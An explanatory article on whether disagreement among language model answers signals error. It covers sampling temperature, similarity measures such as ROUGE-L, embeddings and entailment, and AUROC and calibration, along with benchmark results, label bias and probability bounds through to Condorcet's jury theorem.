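# Disagreement between model outputs as a sign of error: what similarity measures reveal about correctness

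## What it means to use disagreement as a sign of error

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. One way to look for errors without an answer key is to compare several answers to the same question. If the answers differ, at least one of them may be wrong, and if they match, that may be evidence that they are correct. How useful this comparison is depends on how models go wrong, especially how often they go wrong in the same way.

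*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses the example of asking two models what year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct answer is 1941. If each model replies with a year, there are four possible kinds of outcome.

| First model | Second model | What a comparison shows | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1941 | agreement | none |
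| 1941 | 1942 | disagreement | one |
| 1942 | 1940 | disagreement | two |
| 1942 | 1942 | agreement | two |

Someone who sees only the replies can tell only whether they agree. If two replies give different years for the same event, at least one is wrong, because the question has one right answer. The disagreement is a reason to check, though it doesn't show which reply is wrong or whether both are. Two replies of 1942 give no such reason, because someone who doesn't already know the date can't tell whether 1942 is right. The problem is worse on yes/no questions, where two wrong replies always match, so every joint error stays hidden.

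When several models get the same question wrong, their answers sometimes differ and sometimes match. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 and attributed to three universities, and none had the title or the year right. Comparing the replies would have signalled an error. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that miss a multiple-choice question tend to pick the same wrong option, in which case comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

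The table assumes that each question has a single right answer. Many requests have several good answers, so two outputs can differ without either being wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testbed that runs many models on the same software tasks, therefore treats a difference as a reason to verify and relies on stronger evidence to decide whether there is an error. The testbed's developers discovered the method's value by accident when they tried a second model to save money. Its output differed from the first model's on one unit, and the difference exposed a faulty translation that they had already accepted.

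### Why anyone wants such a signal

Comparing model outputs to find errors only makes sense without an answer key, because with one, the answers could be graded directly. Developers have keys for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which they test models, but rarely for the questions people ask in daily use, since people mostly ask what they do not know, and having an expert check every reply would cost more than the system saves.

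*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, concluded that users could not detect the model's confident errors, and looked for a signal that could detect them and takes little computation. A model's own probabilities help in some cases, because spreading probability over many possible words is a measurable sign of uncertainty. But as Gorbett and Jana point out, a model can also put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, and then its internal confidence gives no warning. Their example is a medical assistant that confidently states the wrong drug interaction.

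Models also don't reliably decline to answer when they lack the fact. Kalai and colleagues trace this partly to the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Tuning models for such tests teaches them to guess, and their guesses look like answers based on facts they have learned.

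Microsoft already sells the comparison of model outputs as a product feature. It announced the feature, Council, in a blog post titled *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). Council sends one research question to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model at once. Each writes a full report, and another model summarises where the two agree and diverge. On its support page, Microsoft tells users that they can then choose an output "with higher confidence". Whether agreement between two models justifies the extra confidence is an empirical question.

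### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison is to ask one model the same question several times. The answers can differ because most language models generate text by sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose that a model answering the war question gives "1941" a probability of 0.6, "1942" 0.3 and "1940" 0.1, and that each year is one token. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts these probabilities before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so most samples are 1941. At 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the samples vary more. At 0, the software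 always takes the most probable token.

Ten samples at temperature 0 will nearly always agree, even if the model's most probable answer is wrong, so an agreement score means little without the temperature. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines, an AI company, notes in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services still return varying outputs at that setting, and The Decoder reports in *thinking machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* that server load is one cause.

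Some newer models no longer let users choose the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer posted an error message stating that the model supports only the default value of 1. A table by forum users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists similar limits for OpenAI's reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), with exceptions when reasoning is switched off. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Anthropic's model ignores the setting. Users can still resample these models, but only with the amount of randomness the provider has chosen.

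Resampling can catch instability. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and there are 364 wrong dates, so guesses rarely coincide. When the researchers asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned only "2" or "3" in ten trials. The correct answer is one. With so few plausible answers, two samples could easily match and both be wrong. In the extreme case, called a self-consistent error, a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and no amount of resampling will expose it.

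One variant turns off the model's randomness and changes how the input is presented. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) draw the same data as a chart in eight visual styles and ask a model the same question about each. The right answer stays the same, so any change in the reply comes from the model's sensitivity to style.

Comparing answers from different models is meant to catch errors that a single model makes repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) has several separately trained models solve each problem once, without seeing one another's work. The agreement score is the share of models that gave the most common answer, so if three out of four models agree, the score is 0.75. Models with different training should make different mistakes, so when one model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, another should contradict it. This doesn't work when the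 models have learned the same misconception.

One model can also score text that another has written. Gorbett and Jana had Llama-3-8B answer the war question, and it produced "1942". They then fed the question and this answer to a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the probability it assigned to each token of the answer. Qwen gave "1942" a low probability, which they treat as a sign of disagreement. The second model doesn't have to write an answer, so the method takes little compute. However, the score depends on wording as well as content, so a correct answer can look like an error if the second model assigns its phrasing a low probability. And if the second model also assigns "1942" a high probability, the score will not flag the error, so the hidden outcome in the table can still occur with this method.

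Asking a model to review or judge a draft is less direct than comparing outputs, because the model's judgment can itself be wrong. If several models judge the draft, they may agree or disagree, which again raises the question of what their agreement or disagreement shows about correctness.

### Ranking answers and trusting the number

All these methods produce an error signal, a number that can be computed without knowing the correct answer and should be higher when the model's answer is wrong. One example is one minus the agreement score. Testing whether the signal is higher for wrong answers requires knowing the correct ones, so researchers test it on benchmarks and hope the result holds in everyday use.

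The usual test is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, the AUROC is the chance that the wrong one has the higher error score, with a tie counting as half. Khanbayov and Kurban give the mirror image of this definition, the chance that the right answer has the higher agreement score. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.8 is higher than all three right ones, which adds 3 to the total. The one at 0.4 is higher than 0.1, ties with 0.4 and is lower than 0.5, which adds 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

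The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can rank answers well, even perfectly, without giving a usable probability of error. If every score in the example is divided by ten, the AUROC stays at 0.75, but the scores now run from 0.01 to 0.08. Someone who read them as probabilities of error would conclude that even the most suspicious answer, which is wrong, was 92% likely to be right.

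The numbers can serve as probabilities if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probability of being right matches the share of answers that are right. A system that attaches "90%" to 100 answers is calibrated at that level if 90 of them are right, and overconfident by 30 points if only 60 are. A calibrated system can still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score.

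Converting an agreement share into a probability of correctness requires a record of how often answers with that share proved correct on comparable questions. People are tempted to skip this step because the share already looks like a percentage, but nine matching samples out of ten do not make an answer 90% likely to be right. Other signals have no natural scale. Khanbayov and Kurban rescale each of their signals to run from 0 to 1 before measuring calibration, which puts the signals on a common range but does not by itself make them probabilities.

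Ranking answers by error score is enough for some purposes, such as selective answering, in which a system withholds answers whose score exceeds a threshold or passes them to a person or a stronger model. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and withholds the 25 with the highest error scores, 15 of which are wrong. Of the 75 answers it releases, 5 are wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to about 93%. However, the system also withholds 10 correct answers, and releasing the 5 remaining errors implies that they passed the check. Without graded answers, the operator would know that the system had withheld the quarter with the highest error scores, but could not promise 93% accuracy for the rest.

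### Three claims that get merged

People who say that comparing answers "works" may mean that disagreement indicates error, that agreement indicates correctness, or that the majority answer is more likely to be correct than a single model's, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

If a question has one right answer and two outputs differ in meaning, at least one of them must be wrong. We need to measure how many errors produce disagreement, and how often disagreement occurs when the answer being checked is correct.

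Agreement comes with no such logical guarantee. The reason to trust it is the same as the reason to trust several witnesses over one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of models that judge other models' output, describes this intuition but points out that witnesses who make the same mistakes add less than their number suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban picture a bar for each answer, as tall as the share of samples that gave it. Agreement is the height of the tallest bar, while correctness depends on which answer that bar represents. If the correct answer is 1941, a model that gives it in four samples out of eight and scatters the rest has the right answer on top with modest agreement, while a model that gives 1942 all eight times has perfect agreement and is wrong.

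Majority voting uses agreement to choose an answer, and it can do worse than the best single model even when agreement always indicates a correct answer and disagreement always indicates an error. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 questions right. Models B and C always give identical answers and get 70 right, and their 30 errors fall on questions that A answers correctly. All three then agree on 60 questions, all correctly, and at least one model is wrong on each of the other 40. But B and C outvote A whenever they differ from it, so the majority scores 70. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a real panel whose majority vote did worse than its best member. However, someone without an answer key may not know which model is best, and a vote that loses to the best model can still beat a model picked at random.

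Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Probability theory gives the implications of agreement under stated assumptions about how errors arise. Experiments test those implications by sampling one model repeatedly or by comparing different models. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely one model's samples spread across different meanings. Records of shared wrong answers show how often models agree on an error, which a check for disagreement would miss. Graded data show how often answers at a given level of agreement are correct.

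## How the similarity of two answers is measured

Counting agreements requires a rule for deciding when two answers agree. If the answers are option letters or years, software can remove spaces and punctuation and check whether the strings are identical. Sentences need a looser rule, because a model often words the same fact differently from one sample to the next.

A question about the date of a treaty might get three answers. The first is "The treaty was signed in 1848". The second, "The treaty was signed in 1849", contradicts it. The third, "Signatories concluded it in 1848", gives the same date as the first in different words. A good measure would rate the first answer as more similar to the third than to the second, but the measures that require the least computation do the opposite.

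### Counting shared words

Lexical similarity is overlap in the words or characters of two texts. The simplest version counts shared words. Precision is the share of one text's words that also appear in the other, and recall is the same share computed for the other text. The usual summary of the two is F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first two answers have six words each and share five, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or 0.83. The third answer has five words and shares only "in" and "1848" with the first, so precision is 2/5, recall is 2/6, and F1 is 0.36. The second answer therefore scores more than twice as high as the third, even though the second contradicts the first answer and the third paraphrases it.

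ROUGE-L, a measure developed for grading summaries, also takes word order into account. It counts only the words in the longest series that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "France beat Germany" and "Germany beat France" share all three words, so their plain F1 is 1, but their longest common series is one word, so their ROUGE-L is 0.33. In the treaty example, the shared words are already in the same order, so ROUGE-L gives the same scores as before.

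Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words, turning the first treaty answer into the second takes one substitution, and turning it into the third takes three substitutions and a deletion. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity.

| Compared with "The treaty was signed in 1848" | Same meaning? | ROUGE-L F1 | Edit similarity (words) |
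|---|---|---|---|
| "The treaty was signed in 1849" | no | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "The treaty was not signed in 1848" | no | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| "Signatories concluded it in 1848" | yes | 0.36 | 0.33 |

With these scores, any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts both contradictions. The formulas give every word the same weight, so "the" counts as much as the year. Their advantage is that they need no model, and an ordinary processor can compare thousands of short answers in a second.

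### Comparing vectors

Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, as estimated by a model. One common method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

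Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used this measure on answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They ran each sampled answer through LaBSE, an embedding model that works across languages, and treated two answers as equivalent if their cosine similarity was above 0.75, a threshold they chose with the help of native speakers. The method takes little compute, since each answer needs one pass through a fairly small model and the comparisons are simple arithmetic.

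An embedding can capture the similarity in meaning between "concluded" and "signed" here, but it captures differences in negation and numbers less reliably. "Signed in 1848", "signed in 1849" and "not signed in 1848" share a topic, a structure and nearly all their words. Because a single vector represents the whole sentence, changing the date or adding "not" may barely change the vector. If an embedding model gave the first two a cosine similarity of 0.9, a threshold of 0.75 would count them as agreeing. How often this happens depends on the model, and users can test theirs by scoring pairs of sentences that differ only in a date or a "not".

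BERTScore uses a model to compute a vector for each token in its context, then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. The average of those similarities is the precision. Matching in the other direction gives the recall, and the two are combined into an F1 score. Suppose that each word is one token, that identical words score 1, and that "1848" scores 0.9 against "1849". The two contradictory answers then score 5.9/6, or 0.98. Partial credit for similar words gives the paraphrase a higher score than plain word overlap would, but it also means that the wrong year barely lowers the score of the contradictory pair.

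### Testing whether one answer implies the other

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The treaty was signed in February 1848" entails "The treaty was signed in 1848", but not the other way round. An entailment classifier is a model that takes two texts in a fixed order and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check whether two answers mean the same thing, researchers run the classifier in both directions and count a match only if each answer entails the other. A classifier that works properly will not match an answer that gives 1848 with one that gives 1849, or a statement with the same statement negated by "not".

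The third treaty answer shows why the question has to be included with the answers. On its own, "Signatories concluded it in 1848" doesn't identify what was concluded. A bare "1848" is not a statement, so it can't entail anything until it is combined with the question.

Two-way entailment takes more computation than embeddings because the classifier must process answers in pairs. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which take 90 tests because each pair is tested in both directions, compared with ten passes through an embedding model. Sorting answers into groups and testing each new answer against one member of each group reduces the number of tests.

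The most flexible option is to give a language model the question and both answers and ask whether the answers mean the same thing. The model can use the context, convert units and follow an instruction about how much detail counts. This method requires a call to a large model for every pair, and the verdict can change with the model or the wording of the prompt. The verdict may also depend on which answer the model treats as correct, when it should depend only on whether the two answers match.

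These differences in compute matter less than they seem to when the answers come from resampling. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting false output, found that methods that generate repeated answers consistently used more compute than those that reuse a single one. A developer who has already generated five answers may not save much by using less compute to compare them.

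### Which measures find more errors

Researchers used lexical similarity to predict the quality of machine translations before they applied it to chatbots. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried to predict quality without a human reference translation. They had one system translate the same sentence up to 30 times while randomly switching off parts of its network. They then scored the similarity of every pair of translations with Meteor, a word-based measure, and averaged the scores.

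The system translated an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". Variants of this translation mentioned a silver bullet, a carpenter and a coffin. For a sentence that the system translated well, the variants differed only in small word choices, such as "split" or "gap".

Professional translators rated the translations from 0 to 100. Lexical similarity correlated with their ratings at 0.67 for Romanian to English and 0.60 for Nepali to English, but only 0.17 for English to German (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Fomicheva and colleagues attribute the low figure mainly to how little the German translations varied in quality, since nearly all were good. For Nepali and Sinhala, lexical similarity predicted the ratings better than a system trained on thousands of human ratings.

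Lexical similarity works best on translation, since a bad translation tends to have many wrong words, while the error in a short factual answer may be a single name or number. Even so, the comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that measures of meaning often don't outperform lexical similarity by much on questions with factual answers. The benchmark drew five samples per question on 17 datasets and gave each method the same samples, so differences in sampling can't explain the results. When the benchmark tested Llama-3.2-3B, the overall AUROC was 0.69 for both lexical similarity and BERTScore, and 0.68 for entailment.

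The averages hide large differences between tasks, and the best measure for a task can change with the model. The table shows the AUROC for two of the models.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: lexical | Llama-3.1-8B: BERTScore | Llama-3.1-8B: entailment | Qwen3-14B: lexical | Qwen3-14B: BERTScore | Qwen3-14B: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
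| Writing from supplied documents | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| School mathematics | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Theorem-based science questions | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

For all four models that the benchmark covers in full, entailment did best on summaries and on text written from supplied documents, and was close to guessing on the theorem questions. A plausible reason is that entailment classifiers are trained mostly on ordinary sentences, whereas the answers to theorem questions are worked derivations, but the benchmark did not test that explanation. On school mathematics, entailment was the best of the three measures for one of the two models in the table and the worst for the other.

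The methods differ in more than their measure of similarity, because the BERTScore and entailment methods compare one main answer with each of the samples, while the lexical method measures agreement across the samples. The four models are also small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Still, the results are a good reason to test a simpler measure on the task at hand before using a more sophisticated one.

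### Long answers

A single similarity score for two long texts can hide a false claim, and it doesn't show which sentence needs checking. Word overlap can rate almost all long texts as similar. If two 120-word reports are identical except for one year, 119 words match and the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.99. Strict two-way entailment can rate almost all long texts as different, because each text must entail the other. If one report mentions a detail that the other leaves out, the two count as disagreeing even when both are accurate.

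Answers can be compared claim by claim. A language model first rewrites an answer as a list of short statements that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with "the treaty". An entailment classifier or a judging model then checks whether each of the other sampled answers supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Each statement gets its own error score, such as the share of samples that contradict it.

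Suppose an answer contains ten claims and there are five other samples. All five support nine of the claims, but four contradict the tenth, a date, which gives it an error score of 0.8. That score is a clear warning, but the average over all ten claims is only 0.08, which hides it. Using the highest score instead of the average keeps the warning, but it also makes false alarms more likely for long answers, because each extra claim gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

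The method also requires many checks, 50 even in this small example, in addition to the splitting. It is unclear whether a sample that omits a claim should count against that claim, since short answers omit many true things. Splitting can also introduce errors by dropping a qualification such as "according to one account". Li and colleagues mention methods that check single entities, facts or sentences, but they graded whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently across prose, computer code and tool use. Their results therefore don't show how much splitting would improve the scores.

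### Differences that are not errors

Even a perfect measure of meaning would flag some correct answers, for example when they differ only in level of detail. "1848" and "February 1848" are compatible, but two-way entailment treats them as different. Accepting entailment in just one direction would match them, but it could also put contradictory dates in the same group, because "February 1848" and "March 1848" each entail "1848". Developers have to decide how precise an answer should be before they can decide whether two answers match.

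Questions with several correct answers are harder to score. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) contrasts two medical questions. The hormone missing in type 1 diabetes is insulin, while a medication for type 2 diabetes could be metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor. If a model divides its samples evenly among insulin and two other hormones, two thirds of its answers are wrong. If it divides them evenly among the three medications, every answer is plausible. The spread is the same in both cases, so a score that depends only on spread cannot distinguish them.

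Tomov and colleagues express this mathematically. Let *p* be the model's probabilities over answers that differ in meaning, and let *p*\* be the true distribution of correct answers. The model's total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

CE(*p*\*, *p*) = H(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

The entropy H(*p*\*) measures how spread out the correct answers are. The divergence KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero if they are identical. When there is one correct answer, H(*p*\*) is zero and the divergence is −log of the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on the correct answer, so the divergence is large.

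That implication fails when a question has several correct answers. Suppose the model gives each of three answers a probability of 1/3. If the true probabilities are also 1/3 each, the divergence is 0. If only one answer is correct, the divergence is log 3, about 1.10. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases. The researchers prove that for any *p*, one possible true distribution makes the divergence zero and another makes it at least the logarithm of the number of answers.

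They tested this on questions for which they estimated *p*\* by counting how often facts occur together in text. When the question asked for one component of the fire triangle, the estimates were 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. Existing methods for estimating uncertainty fell to near-random performance on such questions. That finding concerns the distance between two distributions, not whether a given answer is right. For example, a model that always replies "oxygen" is far from the estimated distribution even though its answer is always correct.

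Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, did grade individual answers, and found a substantial but smaller loss. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single correct answer, one with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1. To score a measure, they withheld answers, starting with the most uncertain, and calculated how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. On their scale, withholding answers at random scores 0 and withholding them in the ideal order scores 1.

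Every measure did worse when questions had several correct answers. The performance of semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and that of a simple count of the different meanings among the samples fell from 0.45 to 0.30. Correct answers to multi-answer questions had higher uncertainty scores than correct answers to single-answer questions, so more of them looked like errors.

Vague questions can distort the comparison in either direction. For example, "When was the treaty signed?" doesn't specify a treaty. If one sample gives the date of a treaty from 1848 and another gives that of a treaty from 1919, the answers differ even though both may be right. But a model can also give the date of the same treaty in every sample, and then the agreement hides the question's vagueness. Goloburda and colleagues observed the second pattern. The models' responses almost never included a request for clarification,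 and their uncertainty scores were lower on vague questions than on questions they got wrong.

When the researchers mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.44. They counted a reply to a vague question as correct only if the model asked for clarification, so this score partly measures whether agreement can detect vagueness, which it was not designed to do. *MAQA* (2024) compared the two problems earlier. Its AUROC scores fell more on questions with several correct answers than on those in AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions that mostly still call for a single answer.

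A developer can avoid some of these problems by rewriting a question so that it has one correct answer and states how detailed the answer should be, or by asking for the full list of answers and comparing the lists.

### When the grades are similarity scores too

To test an error signal on free-text answers, many researchers count an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer exceeds a threshold. Weaknesses in the similarity measure then affect which answers are graded as correct.

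Some studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference is above 0.3, but this can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference is "1848" and the model replies "The treaty was signed in 1848", recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as wrong. If the reference is the full sentence and the model replies "The treaty was signed in 1849", F1 is 0.83 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

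Using recall alone avoids the penalty for long answers, but it also gives full marks to a reply that lists 1847, 1848 and 1849. Datta and colleagues used a similar rule for their factual questions, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference text. They checked a sample by hand and found that the rule was right in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in the other languages, so a crude rule can work well when answers are short.

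Random mistakes in the labels would make every error signal look weaker without favouring any of them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that the damage is worse when the labels and the signal share a bias, and identifies answer length as one such bias. ROUGE-L F1 penalises long answers, and some error signals also rise with length. For example, the probability of a whole answer is a product of numbers below 1, so it shrinks with every added token, and a signal based on it rates long answers as more likely to be wrong.

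Suppose a model gives four answers: one short and right, one long and right, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. An error signal that measures only length ranks them no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. If faulty labels mark both long answers as wrong and both short ones as right, the same signal gets an AUROC of 1.

Santilli and colleagues graded the same answers in seven ways and compared eight error signals on four models and four datasets. The ranking of the signals changed with the grading method. Answer length alone was competitive when the grades came from word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model graded the answers. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the model-based grades matched their ratings best. Most of the word-overlap and embedding grades matched poorly, partly because a threshold that suited one dataset didn't suit another.

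*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much results like those in published work change when the labels are better. It tested error signals on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged each answer against the reference. The largest change was for perplexity, a signal based on the probabilities of an answer's tokens. On Mistral's answers to a set of real search questions, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58, a drop of 31%. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides the change by the lower score instead of the original one.

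Other results changed less with the better labels. On the same questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.73 for Mistral and from 0.78 to 0.74 for Llama. Averaged over three datasets, its AUROC for Llama was almost the same under both kinds of label, at 0.75 and 0.76. Disagreement therefore still predicts error under the better labels, though some other signals lose much of their apparent success. The average length of the samples, a simpler signal, also did well. When the models saw example answers first, it had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

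Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore, which uses embeddings, did not fix the labels. When used to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on Llama's answers, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.88 and BERTScore only 0.77.

The judge also makes mistakes. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge and ROUGE each marked as wrong 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong. But only 74% of the answers that the judge marked as wrong were really wrong, compared with 40% for ROUGE. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

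Santilli and colleagues add that using one model both to compute the error signal and to grade the answers could bring back a shared bias, one harder to spot than length. They recommend checking any judge against human ratings on each new task. The caution applies to the newer comparisons too. Li and colleagues also took their labels from GPT-4o-mini, so small gaps between lexical similarity, BERTScore and entailment in their results could reflect the judge's mistakes.

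## What probability theory says about agreement and error

Suppose the similarity measure makes no mistakes and every question has exactly one correct answer. Two models answer the same questions, and we see only whether their answers match. We can then draw some conclusions about their errors with certainty, but others require more information than the answers provide.

### What is certain

Two different answers to a question can't both be right, so whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 30 of 100 questions, they made at least 30 errors between them, and at least one of them made 15 or more. A claim that each model got 95 of those questions right must be false, because they would then have made only 10 errors in total.

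The argument extends to more than two answers. Only one group of matching answers can be correct, so if five samples split three to two, at least two are wrong, and all five may be.

Disagreement between two models puts a lower limit on their error rates, but their answers alone can't give an upper limit, because two models that always agree could both be wrong every time.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this for yes/no labels. Suppose that a panel of models labels comments as toxic or harmless, and we want to know the share θ that really are toxic. Let *q*₁(*u*) be the chance that a toxic comment receives a particular pattern of labels *u*, and *q*₀(*u*) the chance that a harmless one does. The observed frequency of the pattern is

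P(*u*) = (1 − θ) *q*₀(*u*) + θ *q*₁(*u*)

The labels might be unrelated to the truth, in which case *q*₀ and *q*₁ both equal P. The equation then holds for any θ from 0 to 1, so the same labels could come from a collection with no toxic comments or one with only toxic comments. Adding models or rewording the prompts doesn't change this. Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones doesn't help either, because the two could still be equal.

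Graded data help. If the panel unanimously labels 40% of the comments toxic, and a check against known answers shows that at least 90% of such labels are right, then at least 36% of the comments are toxic. Recording which models agreed also helps. In an application with three named models, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the range of possible values for θ by using each model's accuracy instead of counting votes.

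### The chance that an agreed answer is wrong

How far to trust agreement between two models depends on four numbers. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the models' error rates, and let *w* be the share of questions that both get wrong. The matching rate *s* is the share of those questions on which they give the same wrong answer.

Both models are right on a share 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + *w* of the questions. (Subtracting both error rates removes the jointly missed questions twice, so *w* has to be added back once.) They agree on a wrong answer on a share *ws*. Adding the two gives the total rate of agreement, so the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

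*ws* / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + *w* + *ws*)

If we use the second model to check the first, an error by the first escapes only when the second gives the same wrong answer. Disagreement therefore catches this share of the first model's errors:

1 − *ws* / *e*₁

If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong, *w*, is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they also pick wrong options at random on four-option questions, the probability that their answers match when both are wrong, *s*, is 1/3. If their errors are correlated, *w* might be 0.15 and *s* 0.6. Three quarters of each model's errors would then be on questions that the other model also misses.

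| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 10% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 6% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 9% |
| Total agreement | 65% | 84% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 11% |
| First model's errors that disagreement catches | 93% | 55% |
| Chance that the first model is wrong when the two disagree | 54% | 69% |

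The correlated pair's agreed answers are five times as likely to be wrong as the other pair's, and almost half of the first model's errors produce no disagreement. Someone without an answer key would probably still find the correlated pair more reassuring, because it agrees more often.

Disagreement between the correlated pair is, however, a more reliable warning of error. The second model contradicts a correct answer from the first on 5% of questions, compared with 16% in the independent case. Correlation therefore reduces both false alarms and detections, but here the loss of detections matters more for ranking. For a signal with only two values, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it does not flag. That gives 0.87 for the independent pair and 0.74 for the correlated one.

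Question format also matters. On yes/no questions, *s* is always 1, so even when the models' errors are independent, 6% of agreed answers are wrong and disagreement reveals only 80% of the first model's errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting agreement among many judges. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

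If independent voters are each 80% accurate, a majority vote among three is right 89.6% of the time, among five 94.2% and among eleven 98.8%. This follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches each voter's accuracy, *p*, so the majority becomes more likely to be right if *p* is above one half and more likely to be wrong if *p* is below it. Three voters who are each 40% accurate have a correct majority only 35% of the time.

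The weak point is the assumption that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes are not necessarily independent just because voters don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret, for example, have still heard the same witnesses. If one juror reaches the wrong verdict, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too.

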